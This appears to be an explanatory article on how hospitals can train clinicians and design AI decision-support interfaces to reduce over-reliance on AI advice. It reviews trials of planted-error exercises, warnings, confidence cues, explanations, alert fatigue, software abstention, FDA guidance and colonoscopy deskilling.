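UCSF's teaching resource *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* presents DEFT-AI as a way to supervise both a learner's thinking and their use of AI. It requires no course or new software, and Hill tells supervisors they can use it on the next day's ward round. It has no exam, so the supervisor judges from the conversation whether the trainee has learned anything. Abdulnour and colleagues based DEFT-AI on more than 70 publications on education, cognition and work with AI. That research makes the steps plausible, but it doesn't show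 that trainees who follow them catch more errors.

The method also depends on the supervisor. *Bridging the Implementation Gap in Medical AI Education* says that most clinicians report limited confidence in teaching or evaluating reasoning that involves AI, and recommends that hospitals give them protected time to learn. Without that time, a supervisor may know less about the LLM than the trainee does.

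*From authoring to editing* extends the approach to software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. After a simulated consultation, students check the note for factual errors, omissions, invented details and statements attributed to the wrong person. This is a good first exercise because the students heard the conversation and can compare the note with what they remember.

### An exercise for students before their hospital placements

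Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried out an exercise with second-year medical students who had not yet begun their hospital ward placements (clerkships). The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked through a case in a web application with a built-in chatbot. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot, and rated how much it had influenced them. The researchers scored both rankings against criteria set beforehand.

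Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the AI, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. Students with the weakest first rankings gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve. A student who began with a perfect ranking could not improve and could only stay the same or do worse.

The students' ratings of the AI's influence are more informative about over-reliance. Students whose accuracy changed, whether it rose or fell, rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Hayden and colleagues therefore recommend following the exercise with a teacher-led discussion.

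The exercise can't show that the lecture helped, because every student heard it. No students revised their rankings without the AI either, so some of the 65 might have improved just by looking at the case again.

### How to train with planted errors

A teacher can plant errors in the AI's answers and use such an exercise to train clinicians directly to spot them. The training has four steps.

1. The trainee studies a case alone and records an answer, with her confidence in it.
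2. She sees an answer from the AI. It is correct in most cases, but in some the teacher has inserted a wrong suggestion or removed an important finding. She doesn't know which.
3. She keeps or revises her answer and writes down why.
4. The teacher reveals the correct answer and discusses both kinds of mistake, following bad advice and rejecting good advice.

The feedback depends on how the trainee's answer changed.

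| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What the teacher discusses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | What gave the error away, or whether she was lucky |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The finding that contradicted the AI, and why she gave it up |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Whether she checked the evidence or just deferred |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The evidence she dismissed |

Trainees graded only on catching an AI's faults could get full marks by rejecting every answer. Training that shows people an AI's mistakes could also teach them algorithm aversion. Teachers can reduce that risk by making most of the answers correct and by telling trainees how often the real tool is wrong.

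The discussion should follow immediately, before the trainee comes to believe a planted error. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 students to answer 25 exam-style vignettes with no AI, with correct AI explanations or with plausible but misleading ones. Unlike the Pakistani trial, in which trained doctors followed flawed advice, this one included a group without AI. Misleading explanations made students less accurate than that group, and correct ones gave no significant benefit. Ong and colleagues add that confidence rose with the AI's help, and that students who saw misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong. The trial didn't test whether feedback would have made students harder to mislead the next time.

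Surgeons could use simulations to practise responding to faults that would be too dangerous to meet for the first time in a real operation. Velicki and colleagues want these simulations to include corrupted data, wrong prompts, loss of navigation and disagreement between the software and what the surgeon sees. They reason that trainees may not meet some rare disasters often enough during training to learn how to respond. This too is a proposal, though surgeons have long used simulators to practise other skills.

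### Do warnings make clinicians reject good advice?

The simplest form of training is a written warning on the screen. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one with 186 fourth-year medical students. Students chose between two diagnoses in each of three vignettes, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. About half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

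Students who received the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for students who didn't. Among those who kept their first answer, 60% of the warned group and 51% of the unwarned group explained why they disagreed with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

The warning didn't noticeably increase rejection of the advice, but the confidence interval is wide enough that a warning could have cut the rate of switching from 15% to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. Kıyak and colleagues also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses. They conclude that students gave the AI too little weight, but a student who keeps her own diagnosis when both are defensible has not made a mistake. The trial therefore can't show whether warnings lead people to reject good advice.

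A full course might make clinicians much warier of AI than a line of text does. Warier clinicians can catch more of the AI's errors, but they can also reject more of its good advice. Suppose that without a course, doctors are right in 90% of cases when the AI is right and 55% when it is wrong, and that after the course, the figures are 85% and 65%.

| AI is wrong in | Accuracy without the course | Accuracy after the course |
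|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 86.5% | 83% |
| 33% of cases | About 78% | About 78% |
| 50% of cases | 72.5% | 75% |

In this invented example, the course improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. Experiments often use an AI that is wrong half the time, and an experiment like that would find that the course improved accuracy. In a hospital where the AI was wrong one time in ten, the same course would lower accuracy. It might still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were much more serious than those it caused. Trials should therefore report accuracy separately for cases where the AI's advice is right and cases where it is wrong.

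### What trials with trained doctors can establish

From December 2024 to May 2025, Qazi's group in Lahore ran a companion to its trial of flawed advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a preprint, reports that 60 licensed doctors in Pakistan first took a course on AI, including LLMs. The researchers then randomly assigned them to diagnose up to six vignettes in 75 minutes, using either conventional resources alone or conventional resources and an LLM.

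The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), lists a plan for at least ten hours of training on using GPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating its output. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, the doctors received 20 hours and learned to recognise when the AI is wrong. In the published version, which covers 58 doctors, those with GPT-4o averaged 71% and those without it averaged 43%.

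The gap of 28 percentage points is far larger than in Goh and colleagues' first trial, where access to GPT-4 added two points for US doctors with no training in prompting. The doctors without GPT-4o had taken the course too, so the gap measures the effect of access to an LLM among trained doctors, not the effect of the training. Goh and colleagues also used an older model, and their doctors scored 74% without it, which left much less room to improve than the 43% scored by the doctors without GPT-4o.

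| Comparison | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Trained doctors with and without an LLM | How much access helps trained doctors |
| Trained doctors with flawed and error-free advice | How much the AI's errors cost trained doctors |
| Students with and without a warning | The effect of that warning |
| The same students before and after using AI | How their answers changed, but not why |
| Trained and untrained doctors, assigned at random, each with right and wrong advice | Whether training reduces over-reliance, and whether it increases under-reliance |

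A hospital with more staff than training places could compare trained and untrained staff itself. It could choose at random who takes the course first, then test everyone on the same cases with planted errors before the second group starts. The second group would take the course afterwards, so all staff would still be trained.

### Experience, lasting effects and new versions

Wrong AI advice harms beginners' accuracy the most, although correct advice can help them a lot. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's decision and a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points overall and 13.0 points among students, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students.

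Students may therefore need training in error detection most, but they may not benefit most from it. A student who has never learned what a clot looks like can't recognise a false report of one, however much she knows about automation bias. For beginners, ordinary clinical teaching may be the most useful part of AI training, which is one reason for the European curriculum to require basic endoscopic competence first.

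Using an AI tool for months doesn't necessarily teach a clinician to perform better without it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after they used computer-aided detection (CADe) software. All had standard training on the software and on classifying polyps, growths that may be precancerous. Among the seven who had done fewer than about 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. After the software was removed, the share was 36.3%. That figure was raised by the fact that the three endoscopists with the lowest shares at the start each performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in this last phase. After adjusting for differences between endoscopists, the researchers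 found no significant change from the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. The interval still allows for a modest gain, but the comparison didn't adjust for differences between patients, who were older in the final phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make finding a polyp more likely. The six experienced endoscopists showed no significant change in any phase.

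It is even less clear how long the effects of training in error detection last. The students in Hayden's and Kıyak's studies revised their answers right after seeing the AI's, so neither study shows what they would do a year later. A hospital could find out by testing staff again after six months with new planted errors, since reusing the old ones might only test their memory.

The same studies can't show whether clinicians' skill carries over when the AI is updated. The Norwegian endoscopists used version 2 of their software throughout, and the Pakistani doctors' course covered GPT-4o, the model they then used in the trial. General habits, such as recording one's own answer first, should still help with a new version, but knowledge of a particular fault may not, and could do harm if a doctor keeps discounting a type of finding that the new version gets right. When a department reruns its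 test cases after an update, it can use the new version's mistakes as training cases and tell staff which old faults no longer occur.

### Should clinicians need a credential for each tool?

Hashimoto and colleagues want surgeons to hold credentials for specific AI tools. Velicki and colleagues' proposals for cardiac surgery also include credentialing based on demonstrated competence.

One objection is that general competence is enough. Hospitals already trust a qualified doctor to order hundreds of laboratory tests without a certificate for each. If every major update to an AI tool triggered a review, a doctor who used six tools, each with two such updates a year, could face 12 reviews a year. These would take time away from patient care and might soon become a formality.

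General competence didn't protect the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study, who misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A surgeon can also be generally competent and not know that a particular program fails to detect bleeding behind smoke. The case for a separate credential for a tool depends on whether its errors follow a pattern people can learn. It is strongest for narrow software with known faults, especially where a mistake does harm within seconds. An LLM can be asked about anything, so no list of its faults would be complete. A general course, clear rules on use and a note of recent failures are more realistic for LLMs.

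A credential also needs a fair test, and a short one would often give the wrong result. Suppose a doctor must catch at least eight of ten planted errors to pass. A doctor who catches 80% of such errors in the long run would fail about a third of the time, and one who catches only 60% would pass about one time in six. Software that scores surgeons from video could supply more data, but Velicki and colleagues warn against using it for certification until researchers have shown that its scores reflect competence rather than the camera angle or a surgeon's preferred style.

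### Legal duties to train staff

The original text of Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that use AI, including hospitals, to do what they could to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. This duty applied from 2 February 2025. Unlike the rules on human oversight, it wasn't limited to high-risk systems, so it could cover a general chatbot that staff used at work. Hospitals had to consider employees' knowledge and experience and the setting in which they used the AI, but the article didn't specify training hours, a syllabus or an exam.

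In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty in Article 4 of the EU AI Act with one for the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. Hospitals should therefore check the amended article rather than rely on guidance from 2025. The Act's separate duty to have competent, trained staff oversee high-risk systems remains but doesn't apply yet.

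Brazil's medical council requires doctors themselves to keep up with the known weaknesses of the AI systems they use. That is hard unless the hospital or vendor tells them about those weaknesses and gives them time to learn them.

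## Designing the interface so that clinicians check the right cases

Hospitals and vendors can also try to reduce over-reliance by changing how software presents its advice. Clinicians don't have time to check every output thoroughly, so a good interface helps them choose which ones to check. Suppose ten of 100 outputs are wrong and a doctor has time to examine 20 closely. A random 20 would include about two of the errors, so an interface that marks 20 outputs containing seven errors would let the doctor examine about five more of them with the same effort.

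Designers decide when advice appears, how the software shows its confidence, whether it gives reasons, how often it interrupts and whether it can decline to answer. Each of these choices may prevent errors, but it also takes time or leads clinicians to miss good advice.

### Making clinicians wait or answer first

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people must stop and think before accepting a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Older examples include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

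In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos published the best-known test of cognitive forcing with AI. They asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would cut the carbohydrates in a meal, and gave most of them advice from a simulated AI. Some participants used one of three forcing designs.

| Design | What the user had to do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| On request | Ask for the advice, or go without it | Some users never see good advice |
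| Answer first | Record an answer, then see the advice and keep or change the answer | Every case needs two decisions |
| Delay | Wait before the advice appeared | The user waits even when the advice is right |

Participants who used the forcing designs followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. But users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, as *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) points out. A hospital that chooses an interface by asking staff which they like could therefore pick the least protective one. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited most from the forcing designs.

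Few researchers have since tested cognitive forcing in clinical decisions, and the results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In the trial that compared consulting GPT-4 before or after answering, doctors who had to answer first scored no higher, but the AI in that trial was usually right.

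Extra thought may not help a clinician who lacks the knowledge to spot an error. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that measures aimed only at bias have had inconsistent benefits. Asking clinicians for their own answer first may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards.

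Forcing also takes time, and it is easy to underestimate how much. Suppose software is wrong in 5% of cases, and a 30-second delay lowers the share of its errors that doctors follow from 60% to 40%. Over 1,000 cases, doctors would avoid ten errors and spend more than eight hours waiting, or 50 minutes for each error avoided. If the delay applied only to 200 doubtful cases that contained 35 of the 50 errors, doctors would avoid seven errors and wait about 14 minutes for each. Selective forcing therefore takes much less time per error avoided, but it requires a way to identify doubtful cases. In an emergency, even a short delay may do more harm than the errors it prevents.

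### A traffic light for an LLM's advice

An LLM's stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers to check. In a preprint posted on 2 June 2026, Qazi's group in Lahore tried using several LLMs to rate each recommendation. The group had earlier measured how much flawed advice from GPT-4o lowered doctors' scores.

Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 72 doctors, all trained in using AI, to one of two versions of a screen. Both groups diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 if they wished. The researchers had put deliberate, clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues:

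- a benchmark cue, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions
- a case-specific cue, which gave a numerical rating of the recommendation and a coloured light, both based on the average rating from three LLMs.

According to Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, the light would be red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only if all three models' confidence was 100%. The screen would keep its standard safety warning even when the light was green. Doctors would have about 75 minutes for the six cases, and all of them would see the same prepared recommendations, so skill at writing prompts could not affect the results.

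Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The reviewers who marked the answers did not know which group each doctor was in. The trial recruited more than the 50 doctors originally planned, according to the copy of its registration at Syfrah (2026), which made the estimate more precise.

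The scoring plan gave 18 points for the best final diagnosis and nine for a reasonable one, but only one point for each correct supporting or opposing finding. In Goh and colleagues' first trial, the lists of diagnoses and findings accounted for most of the points. The new score depends more on the decision that would affect the patient, and a doctor can gain many points by abandoning one wrong diagnosis.

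The 7.6-point gain is an average over vignettes with sound advice and vignettes with flawed advice. If the cues helped only when the advice was flawed, the gain on those three vignettes was about 15 points. But some of the gain may have come from doctors accepting more of the sound advice, which would be a reduction in under-reliance, not over-reliance. The registered plan includes a comparison by colour of light, which could help show where the benefit arose. The gain can't be compared directly with the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in the group's earlier trial, because the doctors, the LLM and the scoring were all different.

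### Which of the two cues worked?

The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues because every doctor in the treatment group saw both. The benefit might have come from the light, the benchmark figure or the combination. Any extra display about accuracy might also have made doctors more careful.

Researchers could find out by randomly assigning doctors to see neither cue, only the benchmark figure, only the light, or both. With 72 doctors, each group would have 18. To estimate the effect of the light, researchers would compare the 36 doctors who saw it with the 36 who didn't, and they would do the same for the benchmark figure. Each estimate would be about as precise as the one from the actual trial, provided that neither cue changed the effect of the other. Testing whether the cues worked better together would require many more doctors.

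The light seems more likely to have produced the benefit. A benchmark figure is the same in every case, so it can make a doctor more cautious in general but can't help her choose which recommendation to check. It could also have misled the doctors in this trial. If the screen gave an accuracy of 90%, a doctor would expect less than one error in six recommendations, but there were three. But the figure may have helped doctors interpret the numerical rating by giving them something to compare it with.

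The light also has weaknesses. With a benchmark of 90%, an average confidence of 89% would turn it red and 91% would turn it orange, though the two hardly differ. Averaging can hide a disagreement between the models. If the benchmark were 80% and the three models gave ratings of 95%, 95% and 60%, the average would be 83% and the light would be orange, just as it would if all three ratings were 83%, even though the 60% rating indicates a possible problem. Showing the lowest rating as well would draw attention to such cases.

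### When the checking models share an error

The light depends on the rating models detecting errors in the advice. Three ratings are much better than one only if the models miss different errors. Shared errors are likely, because companies train their LLMs on much of the same text. The plan also named GPT-5.1, the model giving the advice, as one of the three raters, alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

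In this invented example, an LLM makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Each of the three rating models misses 30 of the errors, and the light is green if none of them flags a problem. Doctors follow 90% of the wrong recommendations that have a green light and 20% of the wrong recommendations that don't.

| | Models miss errors independently | Models all miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|
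| Wrong recommendations with a green light | About 3 | 30 |
| Wrong recommendations with a red or orange light | About 97 | 70 |
| Wrong recommendations that doctors follow | About 22 | 41 |

If doctors would follow 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations without a light, the light reduces that number in both columns. But in the right-hand column, it leaves the patients affected by the 30 shared errors worse off. Doctors would follow 15 of those errors without the light and 27 with it, because the green light reassures them. If the models shared more than about 43 of the 100 errors, doctors would follow more wrong advice with the light than without it.

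The trial was probably an easy test in this respect, because the researchers wrote the errors and GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own mistakes, and it may be more likely to rate those as plausible. A hospital that wants to use such a light should therefore test it on errors the LLM has made, and count how many get a green light. The hospital could also add a check that doesn't depend on an LLM, such as a rule that compares a suggested dose with the hospital formulary.

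### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Experiments have only partly supported the idea that software is easier to check when it gives reasons for its advice. Seeing the reasons should help because a doctor can reject the advice if the reasons are bad.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a large early test in *JAMA* in 2023, before LLMs were common in hospitals. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. An AI model that analysed the chest X-ray also gave estimates. About half of the clinicians were also shown a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the model.

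Some of the estimates came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these models rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps were supposed to expose the bias by highlighting areas unrelated to the disease.

| AI's estimates | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| From the standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
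| From a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were 73% accurate without AI. Biased models lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, and heatmaps recovered about two of those points, a difference that could be due to chance. A heatmap shows where the software found something but not why it matters, so the clinician still has to interpret the X-ray.

Later research helps explain this result. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Explanations may therefore be more useful if they speed up checking. For example, if an LLM flags a possible lung clot because of a recent knee operation, it could link to the line in the referral letter that mentions the operation. A doctor can open the link in seconds, whereas judging a general paragraph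 about risk factors for clots takes longer and tells her less about the patient.

Spitzer and colleagues compared different kinds of explanation from GPT-4, now an old model. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases either without an LLM or with one of three kinds of output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

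| GPT-4's output | Accuracy of GPT-4 alone | Radiologists' gain over no LLM (95% confidence interval) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Radiologists did best with the step-by-step reasoning, and Spitzer and colleagues concluded that it helped them identify and correct GPT-4's errors. The last column only weakly supports that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. They accepted slightly more of the right diagnoses (91–94%, compared with 81–90%), so the reasoning may have done more to reduce under-reliance than over-reliance.

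Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it had no significant benefit in the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong. As the researchers point out, that comparison leaves out the cases where the type of output mattered most, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped. The 30% in the last column is based on only four cases, and radiologists may have found those errors easier or harder to spot.

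The result for the list of five is more surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too soon. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so readers stop considering anything that isn't on it. They cite research that began in 1978, when Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. People barely noticed when major branches were missing. An interface could leave a blank space at the end of the list and ask the doctor to add a diagnosis, though this too would need testing.

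Step-by-step outputs also take longer to read. They averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. At 250 words a minute, that adds about half a minute per case, or 50 minutes over 100 cases. Radiologists rated the three kinds of output as about equally helpful, so a hospital could not have used their ratings to choose among them. An LLM's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, even when the reasoning is sound, but a doctor can still check its claims against the patient.

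### How false alarms lead clinicians to switch a tool off

An alert helps when it draws attention to a case that needs it. If most alerts are false, clinicians may turn the software off and lose the true ones too.

*When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found 26 to 27 false activations per colonoscopy with computer-aided detection (CADe) software. Most were brief, and often the software had marked folds in the bowel lining or leftover bowel contents. If an endoscopist spends nine minutes inspecting the bowel, that is a false mark about every 20 seconds. She can dismiss each one at a glance, but she has to look away from what she was examining.

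Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used CADe. Some said that false alarms had reduced their trust, increased their mental effort and sometimes led them to switch the software off. Early-career endoscopists tended to respond to every mark and described the software as extra eyes. Mid-career endoscopists had learned to ignore false marks and mostly used the software as a backup to their own inspection. Most late-career endoscopists had stopped using it. Several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved, and still found it disruptive.

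These patterns come from 13 people across three career stages, so they are only suggestive. If the experienced endoscopists are right that the software rarely found a growth they had overlooked, they lost little by switching it off. But clinicians are poor judges of what they overlook, because they usually don't find out about it. Barkun and colleagues suggest that differences in use may help explain why CADe has done better in trials than in ordinary practice, since trial rules keep the software in use, while an endoscopist working alone can turn it off.

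Developers can reduce false marks by requiring the software to detect a suspicious area for longer before marking it. This would remove many brief false marks, but the software might also miss a real growth that was visible only for a moment. The quieter version can still help find more growths overall if fewer endoscopists switch it off. Suppose a noisy version marks eight of every ten growths that endoscopists would otherwise overlook, and a quiet version marks six. If more than a quarter of endoscopists switch off the noisy version and everyone keeps the quiet one on, the quiet one will help find more growths.

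Hospitals face the same trade-off with sepsis alerts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold, tiering alerts so that only the most urgent interrupt staff, and suppressing redundant alerts, such as those sent while a team is already resuscitating the patient. The risk of suppression is that the software may withhold an alert when nobody is dealing with the problem.

A hospital can also send alerts to someone whose job is to review them. In Sepsis Watch, a rapid response nurse looks at the model's output first and contacts the treating team if necessary. Nguyen and colleagues report that this approach was associated with faster antibiotics. They also describe a programme in five emergency departments that combined automated monitoring, nurses who guided care, and remote consultations. The share of patients with sepsis who received all the steps in a US standard of care rose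 from 68.4% to 78.3%. These figures compare two periods, and the extra staff may have improved care regardless of the alerts. Filtering alerts this way also shifts the burden of false alarms from the treating team to reviewers, whom the hospital has to pay.

Hospitals should log how often clinicians leave a tool switched on, as well as how often they accept its output. If clinicians start switching it off more often, that may be the first sign that false alarms have become too frequent.

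### Letting the software decline to answer

Some software can withhold a result when the input is poor or the case is too uncertain. The clinician then has no guess to follow, and she knows that the case needs her full attention.

One autonomous system that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, gives no result if the photographs are too poor. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, who published the trial in 2018, reported that the system could produce a result for about 96% of participants. Patients without a result need another examination, which takes time and money, and some may not return for it.

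Declining to answer can also make software look more accurate than it is. Imagine a program that analyses 1,000 scans and is right about 900. Suppose it gives no answer on the 200 scans where its confidence is lowest, and those include 60 of its 100 errors. It is then right about 760 of the remaining 800, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 95% even though it is no better at reading scans. A hospital comparing two products should therefore ask how often each declines and for which patients, as well as how accurate it is when it answers.

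Withholding the program's doubtful answers helps patients only if radiologists read those 200 scans more accurately without them. The program would have read 140 of them (70%) correctly. If radiologists read 80% correctly on their own but 75% when they see the program's answers, withholding the answers prevents ten errors. If seeing the answers would have raised their accuracy to 85%, withholding them causes ten errors. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI estimates in the middle of the range tended to make radiologists less accurate, which suggests that withholding such estimates is worth testing.

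LLMs are harder to design this way because they often answer when they should decline, as GPT-5 did in the test that offered "insufficient information" as an option. The interface can enforce some limits instead. For example, it could withhold advice on restarting a blood thinner until the doctor enters the patient's kidney function. This takes the doctor a little longer and works only for missing information that the designers anticipated.

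The screen also needs to distinguish "no result" from "no problem found". When the current Epic sepsis model can't give a reliable score because a blood count is missing, a blank screen may lead a nurse to assume that the patient's risk is low. With a message such as "no score: blood count missing", the nurse would know that the model hasn't assessed the patient and that a blood count is needed before it can.

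### What the US regulator says about checking the advice

In the United States, whether the FDA regulates decision-support software as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets them. This version, issued on 29 January, replaced one from 6 January.

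To be exempt, software must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing
2. work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement
4. enable the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

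CADe and other image detection software does not meet the first criterion, so it remains a device. Software that uses a patient's record and practice guidelines to list treatment options for kidney failure can meet all four criteria.

The FDA discusses automation bias, including errors of commission and omission, under the fourth criterion. It says the bias increases in urgent situations because users don't have time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore can't meet the fourth criterion, however good its explanations are. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary clinical data, but would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

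Before 2026, the FDA dealt with urgency under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that moving urgency out of that criterion makes little practical difference, and that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

For less urgent decisions, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the data the software needs and, in plain language, how the developers built and tested it. The FDA also recommends that the output point out anything unusual about the patient's data, such as missing or unexpected values. It warns against information overload and recommends putting the details that matter most to the decision first.

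The FDA has become more flexible in its guidance on single recommendations. In the 2022 version, it warned that automation bias may be more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list of options, according to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*. Under the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, such as a specific antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Spitzer and colleagues' results offer some support for this change because their radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came in a list. But that was one small experiment with an old model, and it doesn't show that single answers are generally safer.

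The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do. Developers may sometimes need to test its usability, but the guidance doesn't generally require them to show that clinicians review the reasons or catch more errors as a result. Software that meets all four criteria doesn't need FDA review before sale, so a hospital may be the first to test whether the explanations work. It could give two groups of clinicians the same seeded cases, show the explanations to only one group, and compare how much of the wrong advice and how much of the right advice each group accepts.

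## Keeping the ability to work without the AI

Even a well-designed tool will sometimes be wrong, give no result or stop working, and patients then depend on what clinicians can do unaided. Most research on whether that ability declines comes from colonoscopy, where the adenoma detection rate (ADR) is a standard measure of performance. A higher ADR is associated with better prevention of bowel cancer.

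### Three colonoscopy studies

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), the study that prompted concern about deskilling, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced CADe software in late 2021. After the introduction, the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from about the three months before the introduction with unassisted ones from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction.

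All 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89).

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline at a Japanese centre between January 2021 and December 2023. The study covered 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). Half of the endoscopy rooms had CADe, and the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises or falls after each procedure depending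 on whether the endoscopist found an adenoma. In the rooms without CADe, endoscopists who started with an ADR of at least 25% improved, and those who started below 25% showed no significant change.

In the Japanese study, three years of ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial, called the study's results reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the CADe system. It also contrasted the results with a decline in Poland "after CADe withdrawal, especially among less experienced endoscopists". In fact, the Polish endoscopists were all experienced and were still using CADe on other days.

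A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to another result from Japan. Endoscopists found larger adenomas and cancers significantly more often in the group without CADe, with more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that CADe distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. Patients with more disease may also have ended up in the rooms without CADe, despite the matching. That would inflate the unassisted detection rate, but it could hide a decline only if the difference between the groups grew over time.

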